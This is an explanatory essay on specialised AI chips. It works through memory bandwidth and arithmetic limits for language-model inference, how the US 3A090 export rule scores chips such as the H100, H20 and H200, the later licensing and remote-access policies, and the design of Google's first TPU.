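# Specialised AI chips and what they mean for export controls, compute thresholds and AI forecasts

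## What AI chips do and how they are measured

An AI chip is a processor that performs the arithmetic of neural networks quickly and in bulk. Developers have trained and run most AI models on graphics processing units (GPUs), programmable chips that carry out thousands of calculations at once and were originally built to draw images. Nvidia, a US company, dominates the GPU market. Cloud companies and start-ups are now moving some work to application-specific integrated circuits (ASICs), which handle a narrower set of tasks. Some ASICs can run many kinds of neural network, some suit one type of model, and a few can run only one particular model. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (Patel and Singh, 2026) cites an estimate that GPUs still bring in roughly 80% of AI-accelerator revenue.

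The move to specialised chips matters to governments and forecasters as well as chip buyers. Governments rely partly on counts of operations to decide which chip exports to restrict and which AI models carry legal duties, and forecasters use similar counts to project AI progress. Most of these counts treat all operations as equally valuable. How far that is true depends on what the operations do and how fast a chip can supply them with data.

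### Matrix multiplication, training and inference

A neural network consists mostly of numbers called weights, arranged in large grids called matrices. To process an input, the chip turns it into a list of numbers and multiplies that list by one matrix after another. A language model reads and writes text as tokens, which are words or word fragments. For each token, each weight is used in one multiplication and one addition, so a model with N weights needs about 2N operations per token, or about 140 billion for a model with 70 billion weights. Each multiplication or addition is called a floating-point operation, or FLOP. Engineers use FLOP for the total number of operations and FLOP/s for the number per second.

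Training finds a model's weights. The chips run text through the model, compare its predictions with the words that follow, work backwards to find how much each weight contributed to the error, and adjust the weights. As a rule of thumb, this takes about six operations per weight per token, or 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP for a 70-billion-parameter model trained on 15 trillion tokens of text. Training also takes far more memory than running the model. *All About Transformer Inference*, a chapter of Google DeepMind's 2025 online textbook *How To Scale Your Model*, puts the weights of a 13-billion-parameter model at 26 GB when the model runs. Training it needs about 140 GB for the weights and the optimiser's records, plus a much larger amount for intermediate results.

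Running a trained model is called inference, and for language models it has two stages. In prefill, the chip reads the whole prompt in parallel. In decode, it produces the answer one token at a time, because each new token depends on the tokens before it. When serving a single user, the chip has to fetch every weight from memory for each token, and it uses each weight only once per fetch. It also rereads the key-value (KV) cache, which stores intermediate results for all earlier tokens so that the chip doesn't have to compute them again.

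*Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware* (Ma and Patterson, 2026) points out that prefill resembles training because many tokens pass through the model together, so each weight read from memory is used in many calculations. Decode differs from most of training in this respect, but it is also used in reinforcement learning, a later phase of training in which a model writes many attempts at a task and the developer's software rewards the good ones. *EfficientRollout* (2026) found that writing those attempts took nearly 70% of the time on average. A chip that is good only at inference can therefore do a sizeable part of what a developer would call training.

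### The quantities on a specification sheet

AI chips are usually compared with the Nvidia H100, the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024. The figures below come from Nvidia's specification for the H100's SXM version, which is made for large servers. The arithmetic rates have been corrected as explained in the next paragraph.

| Quantity | H100 | What it mainly limits |
|---|---|---|
| Peak arithmetic | 989 trillion FLOP/s at 16 bits; 1,979 trillion at 8 bits | Training and prefill |
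| Memory bandwidth | 3.35 TB/s | Decode |
| Memory capacity | 80 GB | Size of model and number of users per chip |
| Chip-to-chip bandwidth | 900 GB/s | Splitting one model across several chips |

Nvidia's data sheet for the H100 lists 3,958 trillion operations per second at 8 bits. This figure assumes structured sparsity, where two of every four weights are zero and the chip skips them. The rate for ordinary, dense arithmetic is half that, as How To Scale Your Model's *All About Rooflines* explains, and H100s usually reach only 80–85% of this dense peak.

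Precision is the number of bits used to represent each value. Fewer bits make values less exact, but the H100 does twice as many 8-bit operations per second as 16-bit ones, and an 8-bit weight takes up half the memory and bandwidth of a 16-bit weight. A figure in FLOP/s therefore means little without the precision. The US export-control score, total processing performance, accounts for precision by multiplying the rate of operations by the bit length.

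### The roofline rule

Arithmetic and memory access can mostly overlap, so the slower of the two sets the pace. The roofline rule expresses this in one line:

attainable FLOP/s = the lesser of (peak FLOP/s) and (memory bandwidth × operations per byte)

A workload's arithmetic intensity, or operations per byte, is the number of operations the chip performs on each byte it fetches from memory. Dividing the H100's peak 8-bit throughput by its memory bandwidth gives about 590 operations per byte. Workloads below that figure are memory-bound, which leaves some of the arithmetic units idle, while those above it are compute-bound and would not benefit from extra bandwidth.

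A model with 70 billion weights of one byte (8 bits) each occupies 70 GB and just fits on one H100. To write one token for one user, the chip must read all 70 GB, which takes 20.9 milliseconds at 3.35 TB/s and limits it to about 48 tokens a second. The 140 billion operations for that token would take 0.07 milliseconds at the peak rate, so the chip uses about a third of one per cent of its arithmetic capacity. The rule gives the same fraction, since decode for one user performs two operations per byte read and the chip could perform 590.

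A chip with twice the arithmetic and the same memory would still stop at 48 tokens a second. Twice the bandwidth would give 96.

During prefill, the same chip can read a prompt of 8,192 tokens in about 0.6 seconds at its peak rate, because it fetches each weight once and applies it to every token. Writing 8,192 tokens for one user requires about the same number of operations but takes nearly three minutes at best.

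The 48 tokens a second is an upper limit. For small numbers of users, this kind of estimate is often within a factor of 1.5 of the real time, according to How To Scale Your Model.

### Serving many users at once

Operators usually group requests from many users into a batch, so that the chip fetches each weight once and uses it for each user's next token. Operations per byte rise in proportion to the number of users, and at roughly 300 users the weight multiplications on an H100 become compute-bound. Until then, serving another user in principle takes almost no extra time.

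In practice, an H100 runs out of memory before it reaches its arithmetic limit. Llama 3 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, needs about 160 KiB of KV cache per token at 8 bits, or 1.3 GB for a user with 8,192 tokens of context. The weights leave 10 GB of the H100's memory free, enough for seven such users. Together they could get just under 300 tokens a second, using only about 2% of the chip's arithmetic capacity.

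So operators split the model over several chips. Eight H100s have 640 GB between them, enough for 300 users with the same context. The textbook's formula, which adds the time to read the caches to the time for the weight multiplications, gives about 57 tokens a second for each user and 2,100 for each chip, some 44 times the single-user figure. Yet the chips would still use only about 15% of their arithmetic. All the users share the weights, but each has a private cache that the chips must read at every step, and those reads now take most of the time. (The estimate leaves out the time the chips spend exchanging results, so real figures would be lower.)

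*Mind the Memory Gap* (Recasens, Agullo and colleagues, 2025) found that decode stayed memory-bound on an H100 even with large batches, which engineers have often assumed make it compute-bound. The tests used models of 1.3 to 13 billion parameters. With a 2.7-billion-parameter model, going from one request to 256 raised output from 225 to 7,607 tokens a second, a 34-fold gain where perfect sharing would have given 256-fold. However, the models tested were old and had large caches, and newer designs store much less per token. *How To Scale Your Model* calculates that, for a 13-billion-parameter model serving 240 users on eight Google chips, a cache one-fifth the size would raise theoretical output from about 960 to 4,500 tokens a second.

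Whether memory or arithmetic limits each stage also depends on the workload. *SPAD* (2025), a proposal for separate prefill and decode chips, modelled cases in which very short or very long prompts push prefill towards the memory limit and large batches push decode towards the arithmetic limit. Many large models use a mixture of experts, in which each token passes through only a few of many blocks of weights. This saves arithmetic, but all the blocks must stay in memory, and Ma and Patterson count the design among the trends that make decode harder to serve.

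An operator also cannot increase speed indefinitely by adding chips. The chips exchange small, frequent messages during decode, so the delay on each message matters more than the bandwidth of the link. Epoch AI's *Inference Economics of Language Models* accounts for this delay and estimates that achievable speed per user grows only with the cube root of memory bandwidth. Doubling every chip's memory bandwidth would then make generation about 26% faster, whereas it doubled the speed in the one-chip example.

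### From GPU to ASIC

Specialising a chip can help even when its arithmetic units are often idle, partly because it lowers overhead. A programmable processor must fetch and interpret instructions, and on an ordinary processor core this can take about 4,000 times the energy of the addition being performed. Dally, Turakhia and Han (2020) argue in *Domain-Specific Hardware Accelerators* that GPUs have already removed most of this overhead. Nvidia's V100, an earlier GPU, has a single instruction that multiplies two small matrices, which spreads the overhead over 128 operations. They estimate that 77% of the energy then goes into arithmetic, and 87% with the comparable 8-bit instruction on a later Nvidia design. Removing the remaining overhead would therefore save a dedicated chip at most 23% of the energy in the first case and 13% in the second.

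Dally is Nvidia's chief scientist, and the estimate favours Nvidia's products. It also covers only the core multiplication. According to the article, an ASIC may still do better at moving and storing data, and GPU buyers pay for silicon that matrix multiplication doesn't use. The H100, for instance, includes video and JPEG decoders and 64-bit arithmetic for scientific computing.

AI chips use most of their energy moving data. Patel and Singh put the energy needed to fetch 64 bits from off-chip memory at 1,300 to 2,600 picojoules, compared with a few picojoules for a floating-point operation. These figures are for an older manufacturing process, but the gap has not closed since. A designer who knows in advance which model, or which stage of inference, a chip will run can put more memory on the chip, shorten the paths data travels or leave out arithmetic units the chip won't need. The incentive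 to do this has grown for years because arithmetic speed has risen faster than memory bandwidth. Ma and Patterson note that the 64-bit arithmetic rate of Nvidia's GPUs rose 80-fold between 2012 and 2022, while their memory bandwidth rose 17-fold.

An ASIC is less flexible than a GPU, which can run next year's model after a software update. ASICs also take a long time to design and have a large one-off engineering cost, and *Hardware Acceleration for Neural Networks* (2025) concludes that their viability depends on how stable the workload is and how many chips the maker can sell. If a new model needs an operation that the ASIC lacks, that part of the work has to run on a GPU or an ordinary processor, and the operator pays for both chips. Patel and Singh therefore see GPUs as the default and the main chip for training, and ASICs as the better choice where the workload is stable and the volume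 high.

### Why governance counts compute

Compute governance means steering AI by controlling, counting or monitoring computing hardware and its use. *AI Chips: What They Are and Why They Matter*, published in 2020 by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, made an early case for it, arguing that software, datasets and algorithms are poor targets for export controls, which leaves the hardware. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) makes the fullest case, based on four properties. Compute is detectable because large-scale AI needs thousands of chips in data centres that use a lot of power. It is excludable because whoever holds a chip can keep others from using it, whereas anyone can copy a published algorithm. It is quantifiable because officials can count chips and look up their specifications. Finally, its supply chain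 is concentrated, with one Taiwanese company, TSMC, making most of the advanced chips on lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML builds.

Sastry and colleagues write that the limits of the approach include progress in algorithms and hardware, and narrow models that are dangerous but need little compute. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) adds that regulators have so far relied on developers' own figures, with no independent technical means of checking them.

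Export controls limit which chips a country's companies may sell abroad. Training-compute thresholds attach legal duties to a model once its training passes a set total of FLOP. Forecasters use the growth of computing power to help predict what AI will be able to do and when.

Forecasters in particular need a common unit for different chips, and they usually use the H100-equivalent. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* defines it as a chip's peak rate of dense 8-bit operations divided by the H100's. Google's TPUv7 has about 2.3 times the H100's peak rate, so each one counts as about 2.3 H100-equivalents. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* reported that the world's cumulative stock had passed 15 million H100-equivalents by January 2026. That total covers chips from Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei, but not those from smaller makers of specialised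 chips.

Epoch AI regards operations per second as the single most useful measure, but calls the H100-equivalent an imperfect proxy. The unit is reasonable for training and prefill but less so for decode, because its formula omits memory bandwidth. A chip with the H100's arithmetic speed and twice its memory bandwidth would count as one H100-equivalent, even though it would generate text for a single user twice as fast.

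## The US export rule and Nvidia's H20

The United States restricts exports of AI chips mainly through Export Control Classification Number (ECCN) 3A090, an entry on its Commerce Control List of goods that companies may need a licence to ship abroad. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security added the entry in October 2022 to slow China's military use of AI and has rewritten it several times since. The entry's test for processors has always been based on peak arithmetic performance. The test did not include memory bandwidth, which determines how fast a chip generates text for a single user. Nvidia later designed the H20 for the Chinese market, with low arithmetic performance and high memory bandwidth.

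### The October 2022 test

The Bureau of Industry and Security (2022) first wrote 3A090 to cover only chips that met two thresholds. The chip's speed in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the bit length of the operation, had to reach 4,800. The chip also had to be able to exchange at least 600 GB/s with other chips, counting all its connections in both directions. This total excluded connections to volatile memory, which loses its contents without power. High-bandwidth memory (HBM), the stacked memory beside the processor in most leading AI chips, is volatile, so designers could increase a chip's memory bandwidth by any amount without changing its legal status.

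The transfer limit made some sense for training, where thousands of chips have to exchange results throughout the run. But the rule did not cover a chip that fell below either limit, however far it exceeded the other. The H100's link runs at 900 GB/s, so Nvidia could make a legal version, the H800, by cutting the link speed below 600 GB/s without reducing the chip's arithmetic speed. The A800 was a similar version of the A100, the H100's predecessor. CSET lists both the H800 and the A800 among the chips whose makers disabled links or computing cores to keep selling to China. According to Somala's *Ban the H20*, Chinese companies had already stockpiled H800s by the time the bureau closed this gap a year later. Requiring a chip to reach both limits also excluded the wafer-sized chips of the US company Cerebras, which need few outside links.

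Exporters also had trouble with the scoring. The 2022 text defined an operation's bit length as that of its longest input or output. Many AI chips multiply 8-bit numbers and add the product to a 32-bit running total. Exporters could read the text as counting that operation as either 8 bits or 32, a fourfold difference in the score.

### Total processing performance and performance density

In October 2023 the bureau dropped the transfer limit. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2023) explained that it had learned of chips outside the rule that could train AI models nearly as well as those inside it. The new test used two quantities:

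total processing performance (TPP) = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length, added up over all the chip's processing units

performance density = TPP ÷ applicable die area in square millimetres

MacTOPS is the peak number of multiply-accumulate operations per second, in trillions. Each operation multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a third. The formula's 2 counts this as two operations, as chipmakers' data sheets do, so for most AI chips 2 × MacTOPS is the rate on the data sheet. The bit length is now that of the larger input to the multiplication, not that of the 32-bit total. Only dense arithmetic counts. If a chip works at several precisions, the exporter must use the one that gives the highest score. A chip that performs 300 trillion operations per second at 16 bits scores 4,800, and so does one that performs 600 trillion at 8 bits.

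The limits below come from the text of 3A090 in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025).

| Paragraph | TPP | Performance density | Data-centre chip bound for China |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3A090.a | 4,800 or more | Any | Needs a licence |
| 3A090.a | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more | Needs a licence |
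| 3A090.b | 2,400 to under 4,800 | 1.6 to under 5.92 | Needs advance notice |
| 3A090.b | 1,600 or more | 3.2 to under 5.92 | Needs advance notice |

Under the 2023 rule, officials reviewed licence applications for China with a presumption of denial. For chips in paragraph b, an exporter could instead use an exception called Notified Advanced Computing, which required telling the bureau about the sale and waiting 25 days to learn whether officials objected. Training was the main concern in both tiers, and the bureau described the paragraph b chips as ones that a sufficiently well-resourced buyer could still use to train large AI systems.

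The bureau added the density limits to stop buyers from getting around the rule by ordering more, smaller chips. Suppose a designer splits a chip with a TPP of 4,800 and a die of 810 square millimetres into three. Each piece has a TPP of only 1,600, but its die is 270 square millimetres, so its density is still about 5.92, which puts it in the top tier. Splitting the design into four would avoid the limits, because each piece would have a TPP of 1,200, below every TPP limit in the table, but the buyer would then have to connect four times as many chips.

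The applicable die area includes only logic dies made with non-planar transistors, the raised, fin-shaped kind that the industry adopted at around the 16- and 14-nanometre generations. It excludes memory dies and any area made on older processes with flat, or planar, transistors. Without this restriction, a company could lower a fast processor's calculated density by packaging it with a large piece of cheap, older silicon. A chip made entirely on a planar process has no applicable area, so its density is undefined and in practice only the 4,800 limit can restrict it.

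3A090 doesn't apply to chips with a TPP below 4,800 if the maker has neither designed nor marketed them for data centres, an exemption meant for products such as gaming cards. A gaming card that scores 4,800 or more falls under the rule but can use the notification route. Otherwise the type of chip matters little. The text lists GPUs, tensor processing units, neural processors, in-memory processors, vision and text processors, co-processors and accelerators, adaptive processors, field-programmable logic devices and ASICs. An ASIC that runs one model gets the same score as a GPU with the same peak arithmetic if it has "digital processing units", a condition that matters for analogue chips.

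### Scoring the H100 and the H20

The H100 performs 989 trillion operations per second at 16 bits, which gives a TPP of 15,824. At 8 bits it performs 1,979 trillion, which gives a TPP of 15,832. The rule uses the higher figure. The die measures 814 square millimetres, so the chip's performance density is 19.4. Its TPP and performance density are both more than three times the top-tier limits.

The rates usually quoted for the H20 are 148 trillion operations per second at 16 bits and 296 trillion at 8 bits. Either gives a TPP of 2,368, which is 32 points below the 2,400 limit. The H20 uses the same die as the H100 with many of the computing cores disabled. Disabled cores still take up area, so disabling them lowers the density as well as the TPP. The H20's density is 2.9, below the 3.2 at which the remaining limit applies to chips with a TPP of 1,600 or more.

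The rule is stricter on chips that use their die area more efficiently. If an ASIC maker matched the H20's processing performance on a die of 400 square millimetres, the chip would have a performance density of 5.92 and need a full licence. Nvidia avoided this by starting from a large die and leaving much of it idle.

Somala gives the H20's memory capacity as 96 GB and its memory bandwidth as 4.0 TB/s, both higher than the H100's. The table shows the earlier calculations for both chips, with the same model of 70 billion one-byte weights and users with 8,192 tokens of context.

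| | H100 | H20 |
|---|---|---|
| TPP | 15,832 | 2,368 |
| Performance density | 19.4 | 2.9 |
| Memory bandwidth | 3.35 TB/s | 4.0 TB/s |
| Time to read an 8,192-token prompt | 0.6 seconds | 3.9 seconds |
| Writing speed for one user | 48 tokens/s | 57 tokens/s |
| Users whose caches fit on one chip | 7 | 19 |
| Total output with that many users | Just under 300 tokens/s | Just under 800 tokens/s |

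When serving one user, the H20 reads the same 70 GB per token as the H100, but takes 17.5 milliseconds instead of 20.9. It therefore generates tokens about 19% faster, even though it has only 15% of the H100's arithmetic speed. This is close to Somala's estimate of a 20% advantage in peak tokens per second. On a single chip, the H20's extra memory matters even more than its bandwidth, because it leaves 26 GB for users' caches instead of 10 GB.

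The H20's advantage shrinks as operators add chips and users. It reaches its arithmetic limit at 74 operations per byte, compared with about 590 for the H100. With 300 users on eight H20s, the multiplications take much longer than fetching the weights. By the same formula as before, each of those users would get about 33 tokens a second, compared with 57 on eight H100s. The H20s stay ahead only up to about 50 users. Reading prompts is slow on the H20 at any scale, and training a model would take almost seven times as many H20s as H100s at peak rates.

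Whether the H20 is a weak chip depends on what it is used for. Somala cites an estimate by SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, that Nvidia made more than a million H20s in 2024, most of which probably went to China. A million H20s come to about 150,000 H100-equivalents by peak arithmetic, but would come to about 1.2 million if forecasters counted memory bandwidth instead.

### Ordinary processors above the limits

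A test based on peak arithmetic can also cover chips that few people would regard as AI chips. CSET's study of the rule examined more than 900 products and found that some central processing units (CPUs), the general-purpose processors that run ordinary software, exceeded the limits. Thirteen of Intel's Xeon server processors appeared to fall in the notification tier. Three versions of Tachyum's Prodigy processor and Tesla's D1 appeared to need a full licence. The D1 is a weak example, since Tesla designed it for training AI models, but the Xeons are standard server parts.

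CSET doubts that the bureau meant to include CPUs. The list of chip types in 3A090 doesn't mention them, but a separate, much broader anti-terrorism control that the bureau revised at the same time does. CPUs reached the limits because their designers had added units for multiplying matrices. Sending data from a CPU to a separate AI chip and back causes delays, and software for the pair is harder to write, so some operators prefer to run smaller AI jobs on the CPU. Alibaba Cloud was advertising Xeons for this purpose, and the South Korean company Naver was replacing Nvidia GPUs with them in some applications.

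CPU makers seldom publish a rate that fits the formula, so CSET multiplied the operations each core performs per clock cycle by the number of cores and the clock speed. Suppose a processor has 64 cores, each performing 2,048 8-bit operations per cycle, and 1,500 square millimetres of modern silicon. If all its cores run at a boosted speed of 2.9 GHz, it performs 380 trillion operations per second, which gives it a TPP of 3,041 and a density of 2.0, and its exporter has to notify the bureau. At a base speed of 1.9 GHz, it has a TPP of 1,992 and a density of 1.3, so no notification is required. CSET used the boosted speed where it could find one, and asked the bureau to specify which speed to use.

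This CPU scores higher than the H20 at the higher speed, but it is far worse at running large models. Its eight channels of fast server memory supply about 358 GB/s, so reading the 70 GB of weights would take about a fifth of a second. It would therefore generate five tokens a second for one user, compared with 57 for the H20.

CSET saw some risk in exempting CPUs, because China could use them for inference and move the AI chips they replaced to training. But controlling CPUs would also have drawbacks. US designers could disable the matrix units for the Chinese market, much as Intel had earlier disabled a set of vector instructions on one of its desktop lines. Chinese customers might also switch to domestic processors for fear of losing access to American ones. Intel earned 27% of its revenue in China in 2023.

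### The case for counting bandwidth

Somala, a former staff member of the US House committee on competition with China, wrote *Ban the H20* while the chip was still on sale in China. Somala starts with how the role of inference has changed. Reasoning models write long chains of intermediate steps before they answer, and agents run for hours, so a developer with more inference capacity gets more capable systems from the same trained model. Developers also train the next model on text that reasoning models produce. The *EfficientRollout* measurements support this part of the argument, because decode took up most of the time in reinforcement learning.

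Somala then argues that the rule restricts the wrong quantity. GPUs use only about 10% of their peak arithmetic when they generate tokens, compared with 30–50% in training. Because memory bandwidth grows more slowly than arithmetic speed, each new generation of chips improves less at generating tokens than its TPP suggests. A GPU that is one generation old may still deliver 60–70% of a current one's inference performance. A late restriction on inference chips therefore does less than a late restriction on training chips, because the chips already sold stay useful for longer.

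The article's calculation about efficiency is its weakest part, because an advantage like DeepSeek's is unlikely to last long enough to offset a prolonged shortage of chips. Somala notes that R1, a reasoning model from the Chinese company, cost about 27 times less to run than OpenAI's o1. If export controls left China with a fifteenth as much hardware as the United States, a 30-fold advantage in efficiency would still let it run twice as much inference. But DeepSeek published its main methods, so American companies can use them too.

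One objection to a bandwidth limit is that software can change how much bandwidth a model needs. DeepSeek's multi-head latent attention, for example, compresses the key-value cache by more than 90%. Somala acknowledges that this makes inference with short and medium contexts increasingly compute-bound, which favours chips like the H100. Inference with very long contexts, which are common in agents and reasoning models, remains memory-bound. A fixed bandwidth limit would therefore restrict some kinds of inference much more than others, and its effect on each kind could change as model designs change.

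Another objection concerns what China would do without the chips. It already had large stocks of A100s, A800s and H800s, and its own companies were making processors that could run models. Somala treats this as a reason to act quickly. It also means that each banned H20 would reduce China's capacity by less than one H20, and would give Chinese designers another customer. CSET raised the same concern about CPUs, where the stakes for AI were lower. For the H20 the objection is serious but, in my reading of the numbers, not decisive:

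 a million chips with more bandwidth than the H100 were a large addition for a country that could not legally buy the H100.

### Memory stacks, the H20 and the H200

The bureau first restricted memory bandwidth in December 2024, when it added a paragraph to 3A090 for HBM sold on its own. The paragraph covers memory with a bandwidth density (a stack's bandwidth divided by its area) above 2 GB/s per square millimetre. The H100 gets its 3.35 TB/s from five stacks, or 670 GB/s from each. A stack with that bandwidth would need an area of at least 335 square millimetres to fall outside the rule, about three times its real size. The restriction makes it harder for Chinese companies to build their own AI chips.

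The US licence requirement for high-bandwidth memory (HBM) doesn't apply to memory that a manufacturer has already packaged with a processor, if the package's main function is processing. So in the first months of 2025, a Chinese company needed a US licence to buy a stack of HBM but could buy the same kind of memory attached to an H20 without one.

The Trump administration halted H20 sales in April 2025 and reversed the decision three months later, according to Becher's *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*. The H20's score had not changed between the two decisions, because officials were ruling on a particular product outside the TPP formula.

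On 8 December 2025 President Trump went further and announced that Nvidia could sell China the H200, and AMD its MI325X, in return for a 25% fee to the US government, according to the legal news site JD Supra. The H200 matches the H100's arithmetic performance but has more and faster memory. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put the new policy into effect on 15 January. From that date, case-by-case review replaced the presumption of denial for applications to export chips from the United States to China or Macau, if the chip has a TPP below 21,000 and a total DRAM bandwidth below 6,500 GB/s. DRAM is ordinary working memory, and the total includes both HBM and memory outside the package.

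Introl's *BIS Reverses Course* gives the specifications of the two chips. The H200 has a TPP of 15,832 and a bandwidth of 4.8 TB/s, well below both limits. The MI325X has a TPP of about 20,800 and a bandwidth of 6 TB/s, so the bureau seems to have set the limits just above the specifications of an existing product.

The 2022 rule caught only chips that exceeded both of its limits, so Nvidia needed to lower only one, whereas the January 2026 policy requires a chip to stay below both of its own limits to qualify for easier review. But the new bandwidth limit matters only for chips that need a licence, and under the February 2025 wording that still depends on TPP and density. A new chip with a TPP of 2,300, a die of 800 square millimetres and 8 TB/s of bandwidth would fall outside 3A090 unless officials singled it out as they did the H20. The policy's definition of bandwidth also omits memory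 built into the processor die, on which some inference chips rely almost entirely.

An applicant has to meet several other conditions:

- Exports of the product to China and Macau, measured in TPP, may not exceed half of what the company has shipped to customers in the United States.
- The exports may not delay American orders or take up factory capacity that would otherwise serve American customers.
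- An independent laboratory in the United States must test a sample from each shipment and confirm its TPP, memory bandwidth, link speed and memory capacity.
- The buyer must screen its remote users and keep military users out.

The first condition makes it pointless to design a chip only for China and seek approval by this route. Such a chip has no American sales, so a cap of half its American sales would allow no exports to China.

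How much the policy gives China again depends on the measure. *Regulations and implications of selling NVIDIA's H200 chips to China*, a forum post, describes the H200 as six times more powerful than the H20. The H200 has 6.7 times the H20's TPP, the measure that matters for training and for reading prompts. It has only 1.2 times the memory bandwidth, so a single user of the 70-billion-parameter model would get about 69 tokens a second instead of 57. The gain is larger with many users, because the H200's 141 GB of memory can hold the caches of 52. With all of them active, one H200 could write roughly 1,800 tokens a second, a little over twice the H20's maximum.

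Few H200s had reached China by the summer. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reported, citing three people with knowledge of the matter, that the bureau's head, Jeffrey Kessler, had pressed staff to speed up approvals. But on 14 July Kessler told Congress that exports so far had been "minimal", according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). China's government was also limiting imports. It let ByteDance and Tencent, two of the country's largest internet companies, take their first deliveries in August, according to James's *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (2026). Each company's US licence was understood to cover up to 100,000 chips, but most of those chips had to stay outside mainland China.

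### Remote access and the foundries

A company can use a chip in another country without importing it, by renting time on it over the internet. The Bureau of Industry and Security raised this problem in 2023 and asked cloud companies for advice. Its rule to address the problem took effect on 19 November 2026. The bureau's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) said the aim was to treat remote access more like physical shipments.

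*BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes the main changes. Exporters need a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies that have their headquarters or a parent company in China or another country under a US arms embargo. The rule also restores earlier licence requirements for several groups of countries and extends them to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because buyers there might pass chips on. Sales to US-headquartered buyers in those five countries are exempt, but the exporter must report them.

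Another change affects companies that design specialised chips and pay a foundry such as TSMC to make them. Since early 2025, a foundry has had to presume that any logic chip it makes at 16 or 14 nanometres or below is a data-centre chip in the top tier of 3A090. A designer that the US government has approved or authorised can overcome this presumption by certifying the chip's TPP and density. For other designers' chips, the 2025 text let the foundry or an approved packaging company overcome it by certifying that the finished chip had fewer than 30 billion transistors. For chips without HBM, the limit was to rise to 35 billion in 2027 and 40 billion from 2029.

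The November rule gives designers without approval or authorisation fewer options. A start-up with a new inference chip may therefore find that its first obstacle is the foundry's paperwork, even if the chip's TPP is well below the limits.

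## Google's TPU and other cloud companies' chips

The largest cloud companies now design their own AI chips and pay foundries to make them. Google's tensor processing unit (TPU) is the oldest and supplies the most computing power. It is an ASIC because it does little besides neural-network arithmetic, but it can train and run almost any neural network. Most outside users rent TPUs over the internet instead of buying them, so rules about shipping chips matter less for TPUs than rules about access.

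### The systolic array

Because fetching data takes so much energy, the TPU uses each fetched number many times. It does this with a systolic array, a grid of cells that each multiply two numbers and add the product to a running total.

In a small example, a matrix has four weights, with 1 and 2 in the top row and 3 and 4 in the bottom row. The chip loads each weight into its own cell in a grid, where it stays. Two inputs, (5, 6) and (7, 8), then pass through the grid. The first number of each input enters the top row from the left, and the second enters the bottom row one step later. Each cell multiplies the arriving number by its weight and adds any total from the cell above. It then passes the new total down and the input number to the right.

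| Step | Top left (weight 1) | Top right (weight 2) | Bottom left (weight 3) | Bottom right (weight 4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 × 1 = 5 | | | |
| 2 | 7 × 1 = 7 | 5 × 2 = 10 | 5 + 6 × 3 = 23 | |
| 3 | | 7 × 2 = 14 | 7 + 8 × 3 = 31 | 10 + 6 × 4 = 34 |
| 4 | | | | 14 + 8 × 4 = 46 |

The bottom row outputs 23 and 34 for the first input, and 31 and 46 for the second. The chip fetches the 5 once and uses it in two cells. It also fetches each weight once for both inputs, and it never has to store a partial total in memory.

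The first TPU had a grid of 256 × 256 cells, so it used each input number in 256 multiplications per fetch. When the grid was full, reading 256 numbers per clock cycle kept all 65,536 cells busy. At 700 million cycles a second and two operations per cell per cycle, the chip's peak speed was 92 trillion operations a second.

A bigger grid isn't always faster, because matrices rarely fit it exactly. *In-Datacenter Performance Analysis of a Tensor Processing Unit* (Jouppi, Young and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a 600 × 600 matrix. The 256-wide grid covers it in nine passes, which take a total of 18 microseconds. A 512-wide grid would need only four passes, but each would take four times as long, for a total of 32 microseconds.

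### The first TPU

Google had discussed specialised chips since 2006, but it could run the few programs that could have used them on spare capacity. In 2013 its engineers projected that if people used voice search for three minutes a day, the company would have to double its data centres. They designed, built and installed the TPU in 15 months. The chip was only for inference, and Google kept buying GPUs for training.

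Jouppi and colleagues compared the TPU with two chips in the same data centres, Intel's Haswell CPU and Nvidia's K80 GPU. Their six test models represented 95% of Google's neural-network inference at the time. Weighted by how much Google used each model, the TPU was about 29 times as fast as the CPU and 15 times as fast as the GPU. Servers with TPUs did 14 to 16 times as much work per watt as servers with K80s, or 25 to 29 times as much if the host processors' power is excluded.

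Much of the TPU's advantage came from how it performed under a limit on response time. The developers of one model required 99% of answers within 7 milliseconds. The K80 could meet that limit only with batches of 16 requests, which limited it to 37% of its maximum output. The TPU met it with batches of 200, at 80% of its maximum, and answered 225,000 requests a second, compared with 13,461 for the K80.

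The comparison somewhat overstates the TPU's advantage. The K80 had no fast 8-bit mode, and Google ran it with its speed boost off to limit power and heat. The tests also left out Nvidia's newer Maxwell GPUs, which lacked the error protection that Google required for on-chip memory. On one of the six models, the TPU was no faster than the K80.

The TPU was also short of memory bandwidth. It read its weights at 34 GB/s, so filling the grid with 65,536 one-byte weights took about 1.9 microseconds, or 1,350 cycles. The grid accepted one input per cycle, so it stayed busy only if about 1,350 inputs shared each set of weights. A model with batches of 200 should therefore have reached 15% of peak, and it reached 13% when measured. Jouppi and colleagues calculated that using the same type of memory as the K80 would have made the TPU about three times as fast, but a faster clock would have made almost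 no difference.

Under today's export rule, the first TPU would have a TPP of 736, well below every limit.

### From inference to training

The first TPU was unsuited to training. It multiplied 8-bit whole numbers, while almost all training at the time used floating-point arithmetic. It also treated weights as fixed, and it had no direct links to other TPUs. The second generation, which Google announced in 2017, added floating-point units, HBM and chip-to-chip links.

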